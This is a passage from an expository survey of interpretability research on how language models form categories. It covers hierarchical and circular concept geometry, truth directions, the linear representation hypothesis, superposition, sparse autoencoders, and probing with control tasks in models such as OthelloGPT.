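The split between animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue than the split between birds and fish because "animal", "bird" and "fish" are on the same side and reinforce one another, whereas "bird" is alone on its side of the narrower split. Only one pattern is stronger than the animal-plant split, with an eigenvalue of 3.47, and it gives all seven words the same sign. The main axes of the word vectors therefore separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish.

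Nava and Wyart prove that the splits rank from broadest to finest in any symmetrical binary tree, as long as the association is positive and falls with distance. The theory describes finished vectors, so this ranking is by the size of each split, not by when it appears during training. If there are too few dimensions for all the patterns, the finest distinctions are lost first.

A test of the prediction used up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from below each of 21 starting words in WordNet. For each tree, it compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the theory with those of word vectors from two models. One was a word2vec-style model, and the other was Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Gemma's word vectors were its unembeddings, which convert the model's final activations into a score for every token. For both models, the eigenvectors overlapped much more than they did when the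 words in the same trees were shuffled.

Unembeddings, though, are the part of a language model most like word2vec, because each token has one fixed vector. When Nava and Wyart fed single words such as "Animal" to Gemma and to a small Llama model, the overlap in the middle-layer activations was still above the shuffled baselines but much weaker. The tree that word counts produce describes the model's vocabulary well but its intermediate processing less well. Nobody has extended the theory to how a transformer trains.

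Park and colleagues offer another explanation of the same geometry, based on what a representation of a hierarchy should let a model do. Changing a bird into a fish should not change whether it is an animal, so the vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. They found roughly this pattern in Gemma. Nava and Wyart repeated the measurement on artificial vectors computed from f(d) alone. The refinements were again close to right angles, while pairing words with the wrong parents gave clearly different results.

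Because those artificial vectors belong to no model and serve no function, the right angles alone aren't evidence that Gemma has a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the geometry may be useful for function but "is not driven by it", which their comparison doesn't settle for Gemma. Later layers could still come to depend on a geometry that began as a by-product of word counts, and testing whether they do requires intervening on the model.

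### Circles, maps and a direction for truth

Some structure in text, such as the order of the months, is not a tree. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) noticed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, occur together roughly as often as June and August. The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table with this symmetry are waves.

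The four seasons show how pairwise associations can produce a circle. Suppose a season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors with the eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Using these two patterns as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), in order around a circle. The only other pattern that distinguishes the seasons separates winter and summer from spring and autumn, and it has a smaller eigenvalue of 0.2.

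Karkada and colleagues derive the same result for months and find the circle both in word vectors from Wikipedia and inside a language model. Years in history don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For US states, where the association depends on distance in two dimensions, the leading patterns vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude from such vectors. None of these structures has a natural boundary. If a model has only text about time or place, it may learn an ordering with no categories, and any line between "winter months" and the rest will come from another source.

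One of their experiments bears directly on the distributional hypothesis. They deleted every entry in the table that recorded two months occurring together, then computed new vectors, with 1,000 dimensions, for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other uses). This arrangement came from the other words that occur with each month, such as "ski" with "December" and "beach" with "August". A handful of these seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

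In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the AI research company Goodfire makes the broader claim that such shapes arise because data of any kind carry traces of the structure of the world. In one example that involves no text, Goodfire trained a network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. Goodfire did not give the network the car's position, but the network's activations lined up along a curve in order of that position, which it needs to predict the next frame. A language model learns the structure in its text, so where people write about things in a different pattern from the one in which they occur, the model will learn the pattern of the writing.

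Words that appear near each other often share a topic or a season, and these co-occurrences are easy to count. Truth is harder to explain this way, because a single word such as "Paris" is neither true nor false and no particular word marks a false sentence. Yet a single direction in a language model's activations often separates true statements from false ones on many subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that denies the moon landings is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that encodes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

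The evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of some 71,000 mentioned events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as false. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, but they don't measure whether errors do.

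The demonstration in an artificial world is much stronger. Each training example contains two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. For a large number of possible answers, a model that can tell which kind of example it is reading lowers its loss on the second fact by

H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

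The gain is 0.69 when half the examples are true and only 0.056 when 99% are, but the smaller gain was still enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to separate true from false. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. Until about batch 7,500, it gave the correct answer to the second question even when the first fact was false, which led to a high loss on the false examples. Then a direction separating true from false appeared quite suddenly, and the model became less confident after a falsehood.

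When the input matches what the model has memorized, the two largely cancel, which makes the activation vector shorter. Transformers rescale activation vectors to a standard length, and in this network the rescaling turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. When every training example was true, these fully trained networks formed no direction separating true from false. They had learned the same facts, but the distinction didn't help them predict anything.

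In Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model, putting two false sentences before a question instead of two true ones made the right answer about 4.5 times less likely. The hypothesis predicts this, though Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that Llama uses the same mechanism. In the experiments' artificial world, the "true" answer is the one that the training text usually gives, so on this account a model trained on text that mostly repeats some mistake would group that mistake with true statements.

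### What post-training changes

If categories depend on what a model has to predict, new training should add categories where the new task needs distinctions that the old one did not. For example, post-training should add a category for requests the model ought to refuse, because this distinction is of little use for continuing web pages but is constantly needed in chat.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that post-training adds to a model in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so each latent gets a direction in both. A latent with a direction in the chat model and almost none in the base model (the version before post-training) is a candidate for something post-training added. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the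 usual crosscoder greatly exaggerates the difference, because many shared latents wrongly appear to belong to the chat model alone. After correcting for this, they still found some latents specific to the chat model. These concerned false information, personal questions to the assistant and different grounds for refusing. They distinguish kinds of requests and replies, which fits the idea that the training task decides which categories appear.

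Training may also change when a model uses a category it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues for this in models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. It uses a sparse autoencoder to group one such model's reasoning steps into 15 categories. A person who named the categories without seeing the automatic names agreed fully with them on 8 and partly on 6, so most of the categories are recognisable. However, they are categories of reasoning steps, not of things in the world.

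A model's answers alone are weak evidence of how good its categories are. The models without post-training that did worse on the daxable questions are also worse at answering questions of any kind, so their categories of birds may have been just as good.

### How human the categories are

A model that learns categories from text should agree with people only where writing reflects how people sort things. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this against three classic sets of ratings from psychology, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took vectors for the items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) and used a standard program to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale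 where chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

Every model did better than chance, with an average score of about 0.45 for the input vectors and 0.55 at the best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger, and word2vec did about as well as many recent models. This is what we would expect if the boundaries come from simple word counts.

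The models matched human judgments of typicality much less closely. Shani and colleagues ranked the members of each category by how similar their vectors were to the category's vector, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. The correlations were below 0.2 for most models, and 0.38 for BERT. The tree theory suggests a reason. In WordNet, robins and penguins can both be one step below "bird", so f(d) gives them the same association with it. Any difference in typicality between them must come from the scatter around the average, which the theory leaves out.

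Still, the distance between two word vectors may be the wrong measure of typicality. Rosch and Mervis derived typicality from the attributes that members share, and models can provide a good deal of information about attributes when prompted. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had models rate, for 64 statements about the features of a category, how likely a member is to have the feature and how likely a thing with the feature is to be a member. Depending on the model, the correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. A model with this information could identify robins as typical birds even if its vectors for "robin" and "penguin" are equally close to its vector for "bird".

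Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress more efficiently than people, who keep more of the detail within a category. This part of their argument is weaker. Their score adds up how much information the clusters carry and how spread out the members of each cluster are. The clustering program is designed to find clusters with little spread, which gives its clusters an advantage on this score over categories that people formed for other purposes.

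Another approach is to ask people to judge similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a large collection of these choices. It explains that the task uses three objects rather than two because the third supplies a context. Tomatoes and milk go together when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine. The method gives each object i a list of positive numbers x_i, one for each dimension, and assumes that people choose objects i and j as the most similar pair with a probability proportional to exp(x_i · x_j).

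For example, let two dimensions stand for food and drink, with tomatoes at (1, 0), milk at (1, 1), wine at (0.5, 2) and tables at (0, 0). When the third item is a table, tomatoes and milk have a 58% chance of being the chosen pair. When the third item is wine, their chance falls to 16%, and milk and wine have a 74% chance. Milk has the same coordinates in both cases, so choices that depend on context don't show that the underlying representation depends on context.

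Du and colleagues used this method to compare people with ChatGPT-3.5 and with Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the study drew on 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects, and that 66 dimensions were enough to describe each group's choices. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones. They also matched activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the names of the dimensions behind human judgements. Many are familiar categories ("animal-related", "food-related"), but others are colours and shapes, such as "red" or "long or thin", which objects in different categories can share.

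People disagree with each other on this task, so even a perfect model of the average person could predict only about 68% of individual choices, while guessing would predict a third. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations derived from language models fell short of that ceiling and diverged from people's on visually grounded dimensions. Text contains less information about how things look than photographs do, because writers seldom mention what readers can take for granted.

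The result can also depend on how the model is tested. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The similarities derived from its answers accounted for 80% of the variation in those derived from people's answers to the same questions. However, the paper's main finding is that different tasks reveal much the same conceptual structure in people but not in GPT-3. GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models may be more consistent, but the objection to relying on a single task still applies to the low typicality scores as much as to the high similarity scores.

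Newer models have closed part of the gap. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to rate how strongly they relate 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, while the estimated maximum that the human ratings allow is 0.89. Companies had post-trained these models on human examples and preferences, so we can't tell from this correlation how much of the agreement came from the text alone.

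## A concept as a direction in a network's activations

Truth is one of many concepts for which researchers have found a direction in a language model's activations. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to whole networks and holds that they represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations.

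Even for word vectors, the result depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, completed 75% of such analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version allows exceptions, so no counterexample can refute it. They therefore recommend testing one feature at a time and specifying the model, the location within it and the data.

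Whether a linear probe detects a feature can depend on how the feature is described. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were right only 62 to 75% of the time about whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% of the time about whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. A black piece belongs to that player on Black's turn and to the opponent on White's. If the model has a direction for "mine", the direction for "black" therefore reverses with every move, and no single linear probe can match it on both players' turns.

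### Three claims in one

People who call a concept linear may mean any of three things:

- **Reading:** a weighted sum of the activations shows whether the property is present.
- **Changing:** adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the property in the output.
- **Constancy:** the difference that the property makes to the activations points the same way in every context.

The direction that measures a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and that going from a masculine to a feminine word adds (1, 1) while going from English to French adds (0, 1). A probe that measures gender but not language must give (0, 1) a score of zero, so its weights are (1, 0). But to change the gender and keep the language the same, we have to add (1, 1). Adding the probe's weights instead would make the word feminine but also less French, because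 (1, 0) equals (1, 1) − (0, 1).

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently when we rewrite the activations in new coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that we can multiply a model's final activations by any invertible matrix without changing its predicted probabilities, as long as we apply a matching inverse to the vectors that turn activations into token scores. This can change the angles between concepts, so training on those probabilities does not settle which angles are meaningful.

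Park and colleagues choose the coordinates by requiring concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to be at right angles. In the example, gender becomes (1, 0) and French becomes (0, 1), which makes the probe and the steering vector the same. They prove that the two match in general under their assumptions, and they estimate suitable coordinates for Llama 2 from the spread of its output vectors. The right angles they find are weaker evidence than they look, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, as Lee and colleagues point out.

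This method starts from pairs of words that differ in one respect, so it needs concepts with a natural opposite, which "animal" lacks. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. represent such features as vectors with a definite length. A category with several alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, is then represented by a shape with one corner for each alternative.

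*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of text, that learning to predict the next token produces linear representations of concepts. But the proofs concern the last layer, where a linear step turns activations into scores for possible next tokens. In experiments, probes and steering vectors usually work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

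### Red shapes and blue shapes

Constancy matters most for concept-like categories, because one of their marks is that they recur when other things in the input vary. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how much constancy training produces. Their network sees red and blue squares and circles. Take its average activation for each of the four kinds, and subtract circles from squares within each colour:

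u_red = red squares − red circles
u_blue = blue squares − blue circles

Both vectors are directions for shape, and the abstraction score, α, is the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means shape has the same direction in both colours, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. A score of −1 means they point in opposite directions, as happens with "black" in Othello and with some directions over the course of a conversation.

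To see what lowers the score, let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. We can write any four averages as

μ = m + sS + cC + scX

where m is the overall average, S is what shape contributes and C is what colour contributes. The last term, X, is the interaction. Its sign is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two, so it encodes a combination of shape and colour that neither property has alone. Subtracting gives u_red = 2(S + X) and u_blue = 2(S − X). Yang and colleagues take S and X to be perpendicular, and then

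α = (|S|² − |X|²) / (|S|² + |X|²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |X|² / |S|²

S is called the signal mode and X the noise mode, because the interaction only interferes with recognising shape in either colour. If the interaction is half as long as the signal, ν is 0.25 and α is 0.6. If they are equally long, α is 0.

Suppose someone trains a probe on red shapes only and applies it to blue ones. The probe measures how far an activation lies along u_red. Along that direction, blue squares and blue circles are separated by the length of u_blue multiplied by α, so a lower score brings them closer together. If the blue activations have a bell-shaped spread σ along the probe's direction, and the threshold is halfway between their two averages, the probe's error rate is

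Φ(−α|u_blue| / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With u_blue four times as long as σ, the error is 2.3% when α is 1, about 9% when α is 0.67 and 50% when α is 0. At −1 it is 98%, because the probe calls nearly every square a circle. In a small ReLU network that Yang and colleagues trained on artificial data, the actual errors followed this formula closely throughout training.

### What sets the score

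The theory covers a linear network with one hidden layer, like the one that learned about canaries and salmon, except that its output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden activations. The raw inputs have their own ratio of interaction to signal, νx, and so do the targets, which have νy. The final score depends only on these two:

α = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

If νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.16, the square root of their product is 0.2, and α is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This falls between the scores the inputs and targets would get on their own, 0.60 and 0.72. If the targets are two separate labels, one for shape and one for colour, νy is zero and the final α is 1, however entangled the inputs are. Targets for next-token prediction are less cleanly separated, so α may stay below 1.

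The square root comes from how the modes grow. Let λ be the strength of a mode in the hidden layer, and λx and λy its strengths in the inputs and targets. Then

dλ/dt = 2γλλxλy / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is a constant that sets how weakly training penalises large output weights. While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λxλy. Once it is large, the denominator slows it down and λ² grows in proportion to λxλy. The ratio between the two modes therefore settles at √(νxνy).

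The score α can rise above its final value because the interaction at first grows more slowly than the signal, at only 4% of the signal's rate in the example. If both start very small, the signal becomes strong long before the interaction matters, and α gets close to 1. α falls only when the interaction catches up. The smaller the initial weights, the closer α comes to 1 and the longer it stays there, with no limit on how long that can be. If the initial weights are large and α starts below its final value, it barely exceeds that value. Anyone who measures α at a single checkpoint could therefore mistake a temporary peak for a lasting property of the network.

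Adding hidden layers brings the last layer's score closer to that of the targets. With L hidden layers that start out balanced, the final ratio is νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1)). In the example, α is 0.67 with one hidden layer, 0.70 with three and 0.71 with nine, and it cannot exceed 0.72, the value for the targets. Adding layers would lower the score if the targets had more interaction than the inputs. Within a deep network, the score changes layer by layer from the inputs' value to the last layer's.

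Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small convolutional networks, using computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres that also varied in size, orientation and background. Networks with larger initial weights reached lower peak scores during training. The final score was higher in networks with more layers, and it rose from early to late layers within a network. They also analysed recordings from macaques, replacing colour with whether an object was natural or man-made, and shape with whether it had limbs (tables counted as having them). A probe trained on one group and tested on the other was right 60% of the time in a later visual area and 37% in an earlier one. The later area scored higher, as predicted, but the theory does little to explain why a brain area should score below chance.

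### What nonlinear units do to a direction

A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can create an interaction where none existed. For example, suppose one unit receives s + c and another receives s − c.

| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, squares minus circles is (2, 2) in both colours, and α is 1. After the ReLU, it is (2, 0) for red and (0, 2) for blue, and α is 0. The drop is smaller with a very large number of units that receive random mixtures of shape and colour, where the same theory gives a drop from 1 to 0.47.

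Yang and colleagues prove that in a very wide network with one hidden layer, ReLUs, their leaky variants and a smooth S-shaped activation function never raise a positive score and usually lower it. After training, the score with the S-shaped function is close to that of a linear network, while with ReLUs it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. With ReLUs, separate labels for shape and colour therefore produce a perfect score only if the inputs' interaction is no stronger than their signal.

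To test the effect in large models, they temporarily removed the nonlinear function from one block of layers and measured the score just after it. They gave DINOv3, an image model, pictures of the cubes and spheres, and the score for shape rose or stayed the same in each of its 24 blocks. For Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, the concepts were 18 changes of language, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 pairs of words ("man" and "hombre"). Removing the function from the last block raised the average score from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for every concept. The accuracy of probes trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and fell for only one concept, French to Spanish.

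The probes improved only slightly, and their high accuracy is harder to explain when the score was only 0.2. One reason is that the score compares individual pairs of words, while the theory compares averages. If each pair's difference is a shared direction plus unrelated noise, a score of 0.207 means that the shared part accounts for about a fifth of the squared length. Averaging 40 pairs removes most of the noise, so the averages of two separate sets of 40 would have a cosine of about 0.91. A concept can therefore have a stable direction that is hard to see in any one example.

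### More features than dimensions

If each feature needed a direction at right angles to all others, a network with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 features. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks get round this limit through superposition: they use many more directions than dimensions and let them overlap slightly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate the idea as

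x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector, each v is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength. There are far more features than dimensions, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. The cosine between any two directions stays below some small number.

A plane can hold only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two directions is −0.5, so when only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the last two readings, which are interference. If the first two features are active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement works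 only while few features are active at once.

It also explains why individual units are hard to interpret. If the first feature's direction lies along the first coordinate, that coordinate increases when the first feature is active and decreases when either of the other two is. The coordinate therefore responds to all three features and isn't specific to any one of them.

Features interfere with each other much less in spaces with many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference is typically about ten times that, or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. A network can tolerate this for features that rarely occur together, and training can separate the directions of those that often do.

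### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition leaves researchers with a practical problem: they can see x, but neither the directions nor the strengths. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover both from a large sample of activations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out the standard version:

a = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b₀) + bₑ)
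x̂ = W_d a + b_d

The first line, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of strengths, a. The second line, the decoder, adds up the corresponding directions to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to lower

|x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, the second penalises using many latents, and λ sets their relative weight. A latent is one entry in the list a, together with the encoder weights that determine when it is active and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

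The penalty is needed because a list with more directions than dimensions can produce the same vector in many ways. In the plane, the three directions add up to zero, so the first direction also equals twice itself plus the other two. The strengths add up to 1 in the simple description and 4 in the other, so the penalty favours the simple one. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. For a feature of strength 1, the autoencoder assigns the strength a that minimises (1 − a)² + λa, which is a = 1 − λ/2. A common variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

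Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found an autoencoder latent with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the latent's strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that people name a latent by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, so the interpretation describes those examples and not the direction itself. Two latents with the same encoder direction but different thresholds can have different sets of examples. The measured quality of a reconstruction also depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that only rotations and reflections preserve the squared size of every possible error, although other changes of coordinates can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The resulting latents are a useful description of the activations, but the method doesn't guarantee that they are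 the only one. For example, latents can split into narrower ones or absorb one another's examples.

### Days on a circle

The days of the week are a hard case for the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one direction by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Days and months each appeared in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

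A single direction cannot capture the arrangement of concepts that lie on a circle, such as the days of the week. If the seven days are spaced about 51 degrees apart and an axis runs from the centre through Monday, Tuesday and Sunday have the same position along that axis, at 0.62 of the radius. Other axes separate these two days, but they still flatten the circle and place days from opposite sides close together.

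Engels and colleagues give a definition under which "day of the week" is not just two ordinary features, even though two directions are enough to represent it. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude come close to varying independently. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example of parts that are never active together, since no dog is both a poodle and a beagle. A circle doesn't split in either way, because one coordinate restricts the other to two possible values however the axes are rotated. Real activations satisfy the definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly a group of points splits. They find that days split less easily than typical groups.

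Sparse autoencoders represent curved shapes poorly. To describe a point halfway between two perpendicular directions on a circle of radius 1, an autoencoder could use both directions at a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A single latent pointing straight at that position needs a strength of only 1. Because training penalises total strength, the autoencoder tends to learn many latents that each cover a short stretch of the curve. Goodfire describes a curve on which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder split this curve across 23 latents, whose labels, such as statistical correlation and words beginning with "Hor", do not indicate that the curve represents rhyme.

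Curves also make steering harder. The straight line between two neighbouring days stays close to the circle, with its midpoint at 0.90 of the radius. But between days three apart, the midpoint is at 0.22, near the centre, where there is no day. Similarly, in Goodfire's network for predicting the next frame of a car in a valley, moving the activations in a straight line from one position to another gave garbled pictures, and sometimes the car jumped to a third position that the line crossed. When Goodfire moved the activations along the curve instead, the car rolled smoothly across the hill.

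Finding a circle in a model's activations is not enough to establish that the model calculates by moving around it. Engels and colleagues report interventions in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B relied on their circles to add days and months. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found the circle of months at the word "August", but not at the place and layer where the model combined August with six. There the model had computed 14, as in ordinary addition, and later layers turned 14 into February. The two studies used different versions of Llama, and the circle may still help to carry the month to the step that does the adding.

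Representations of numbers combine several shapes. Feucht and colleagues find circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10, and the other circles help to tell numbers apart. Lee and colleagues list another study that found numbers arranged along a spiral in three language models. Adding a straight axis for size to a circle produces a spiral, which also fits into a few dimensions.

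Such cases refute one part of the hypothesis, the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the claim that activations are sums of sparse features. Engels and colleagues keep the second claim but allow a feature to occupy a plane or a slightly larger space. Yao and colleagues also consider circles compatible with linearity, because an invertible linear change of coordinates maps planes to planes, just as it maps lines to lines.

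Under this wider definition, a claim has to state how many dimensions the subspace has. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, so saying that the seven days of the week occupy a subspace tells us nothing unless we add that it has only two. That more specific claim could turn out to be false, and researchers can also check whether the plane for days is the same in different kinds of text.

Some cases don't fit even the wider definition. One study that Lee and colleagues list found that in the GRU, an older type of network, a token's position in a sequence corresponded to distance from the centre, like the layers of an onion. Every position uses the same directions, so no line or plane belongs to any one position. Researchers have also found no linear form for some relations that models know. In the language models they tested, a linear map takes countries to their capitals, but they found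 none that takes companies to their chief executives, although the models had learned those facts too. The difference seems to depend on how often the two names occur together in the training text, which suggests that a concept's geometry depends on word counts as well as meaning.

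## How to tell whether a network has and uses a category

A probe can tell birds from everything else by using a difference in the activations that the network doesn't use. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* splits the claim that a network represents a property into three: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and the activations for a particular input can misrepresent the property. The paper gives researchers a way to test each claim on a network.

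Much of the evidence about such tests comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, the model from the previous section, which learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and the paper tested whether it kept track of the discs anyway.

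### Is the information present?

Under Harding's first condition, activations carry information about a property if someone can train a successful probe for it, meaning one whose average loss L on new inputs falls below a chosen threshold. If H is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, then

information ≥ H − L

If a noun is equally likely to be singular or plural, the entropy H is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A probe with a loss of 0.10 nats therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.59 nats of information about the noun's number. A better probe might find more, so an unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

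In OthelloGPT, linear probes for black and white discs did poorly, while nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, predicted the board accurately. The nonlinear probes' accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model represents the board, because the list of moves determines the board. Any activations that preserve the list contain full information about the board, even if the model never computes where the discs are. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves and compute the board from them.

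Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn independently of what the network encodes. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. "Robin" might get the label for verbs and keep it in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these random labels, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

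| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear one are about equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the nonlinear probe can also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo groups words by part of speech. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify individual words there.

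That explanation also points to a weakness in the method, because accuracy on the control task depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing two probes on the same activations than for comparing two models. A control task also detects only memorising, so it would not detect a probe that correctly computes an Othello board from the moves itself.

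A weaker probe settled whether OthelloGPT itself tracks the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) replaced the labels black and white with "mine" and "yours", which linear probes read with 99% accuracy. The probe in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) computes three scores for each of the 64 squares, each a weighted sum of 512 activations. Weighted sums can't carry out a long series of captures, so the model must have already done most of that computation.

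The first probes failed because of their labels. With only "black" and "white" to choose from, the natural conclusion was that the model encodes the board nonlinearly. Räz makes a similar point about methods that pick the best match for a unit from a fixed list of concepts, using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best of the available hypotheses can still be false. A probe can also succeed by relying on a feature that only correlates with the property. Millière and Buckner cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for truth did worse than chance on negations of their training statements.

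### Does the network use it?

Harding's test for the second condition is to remove the information. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain and leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way.

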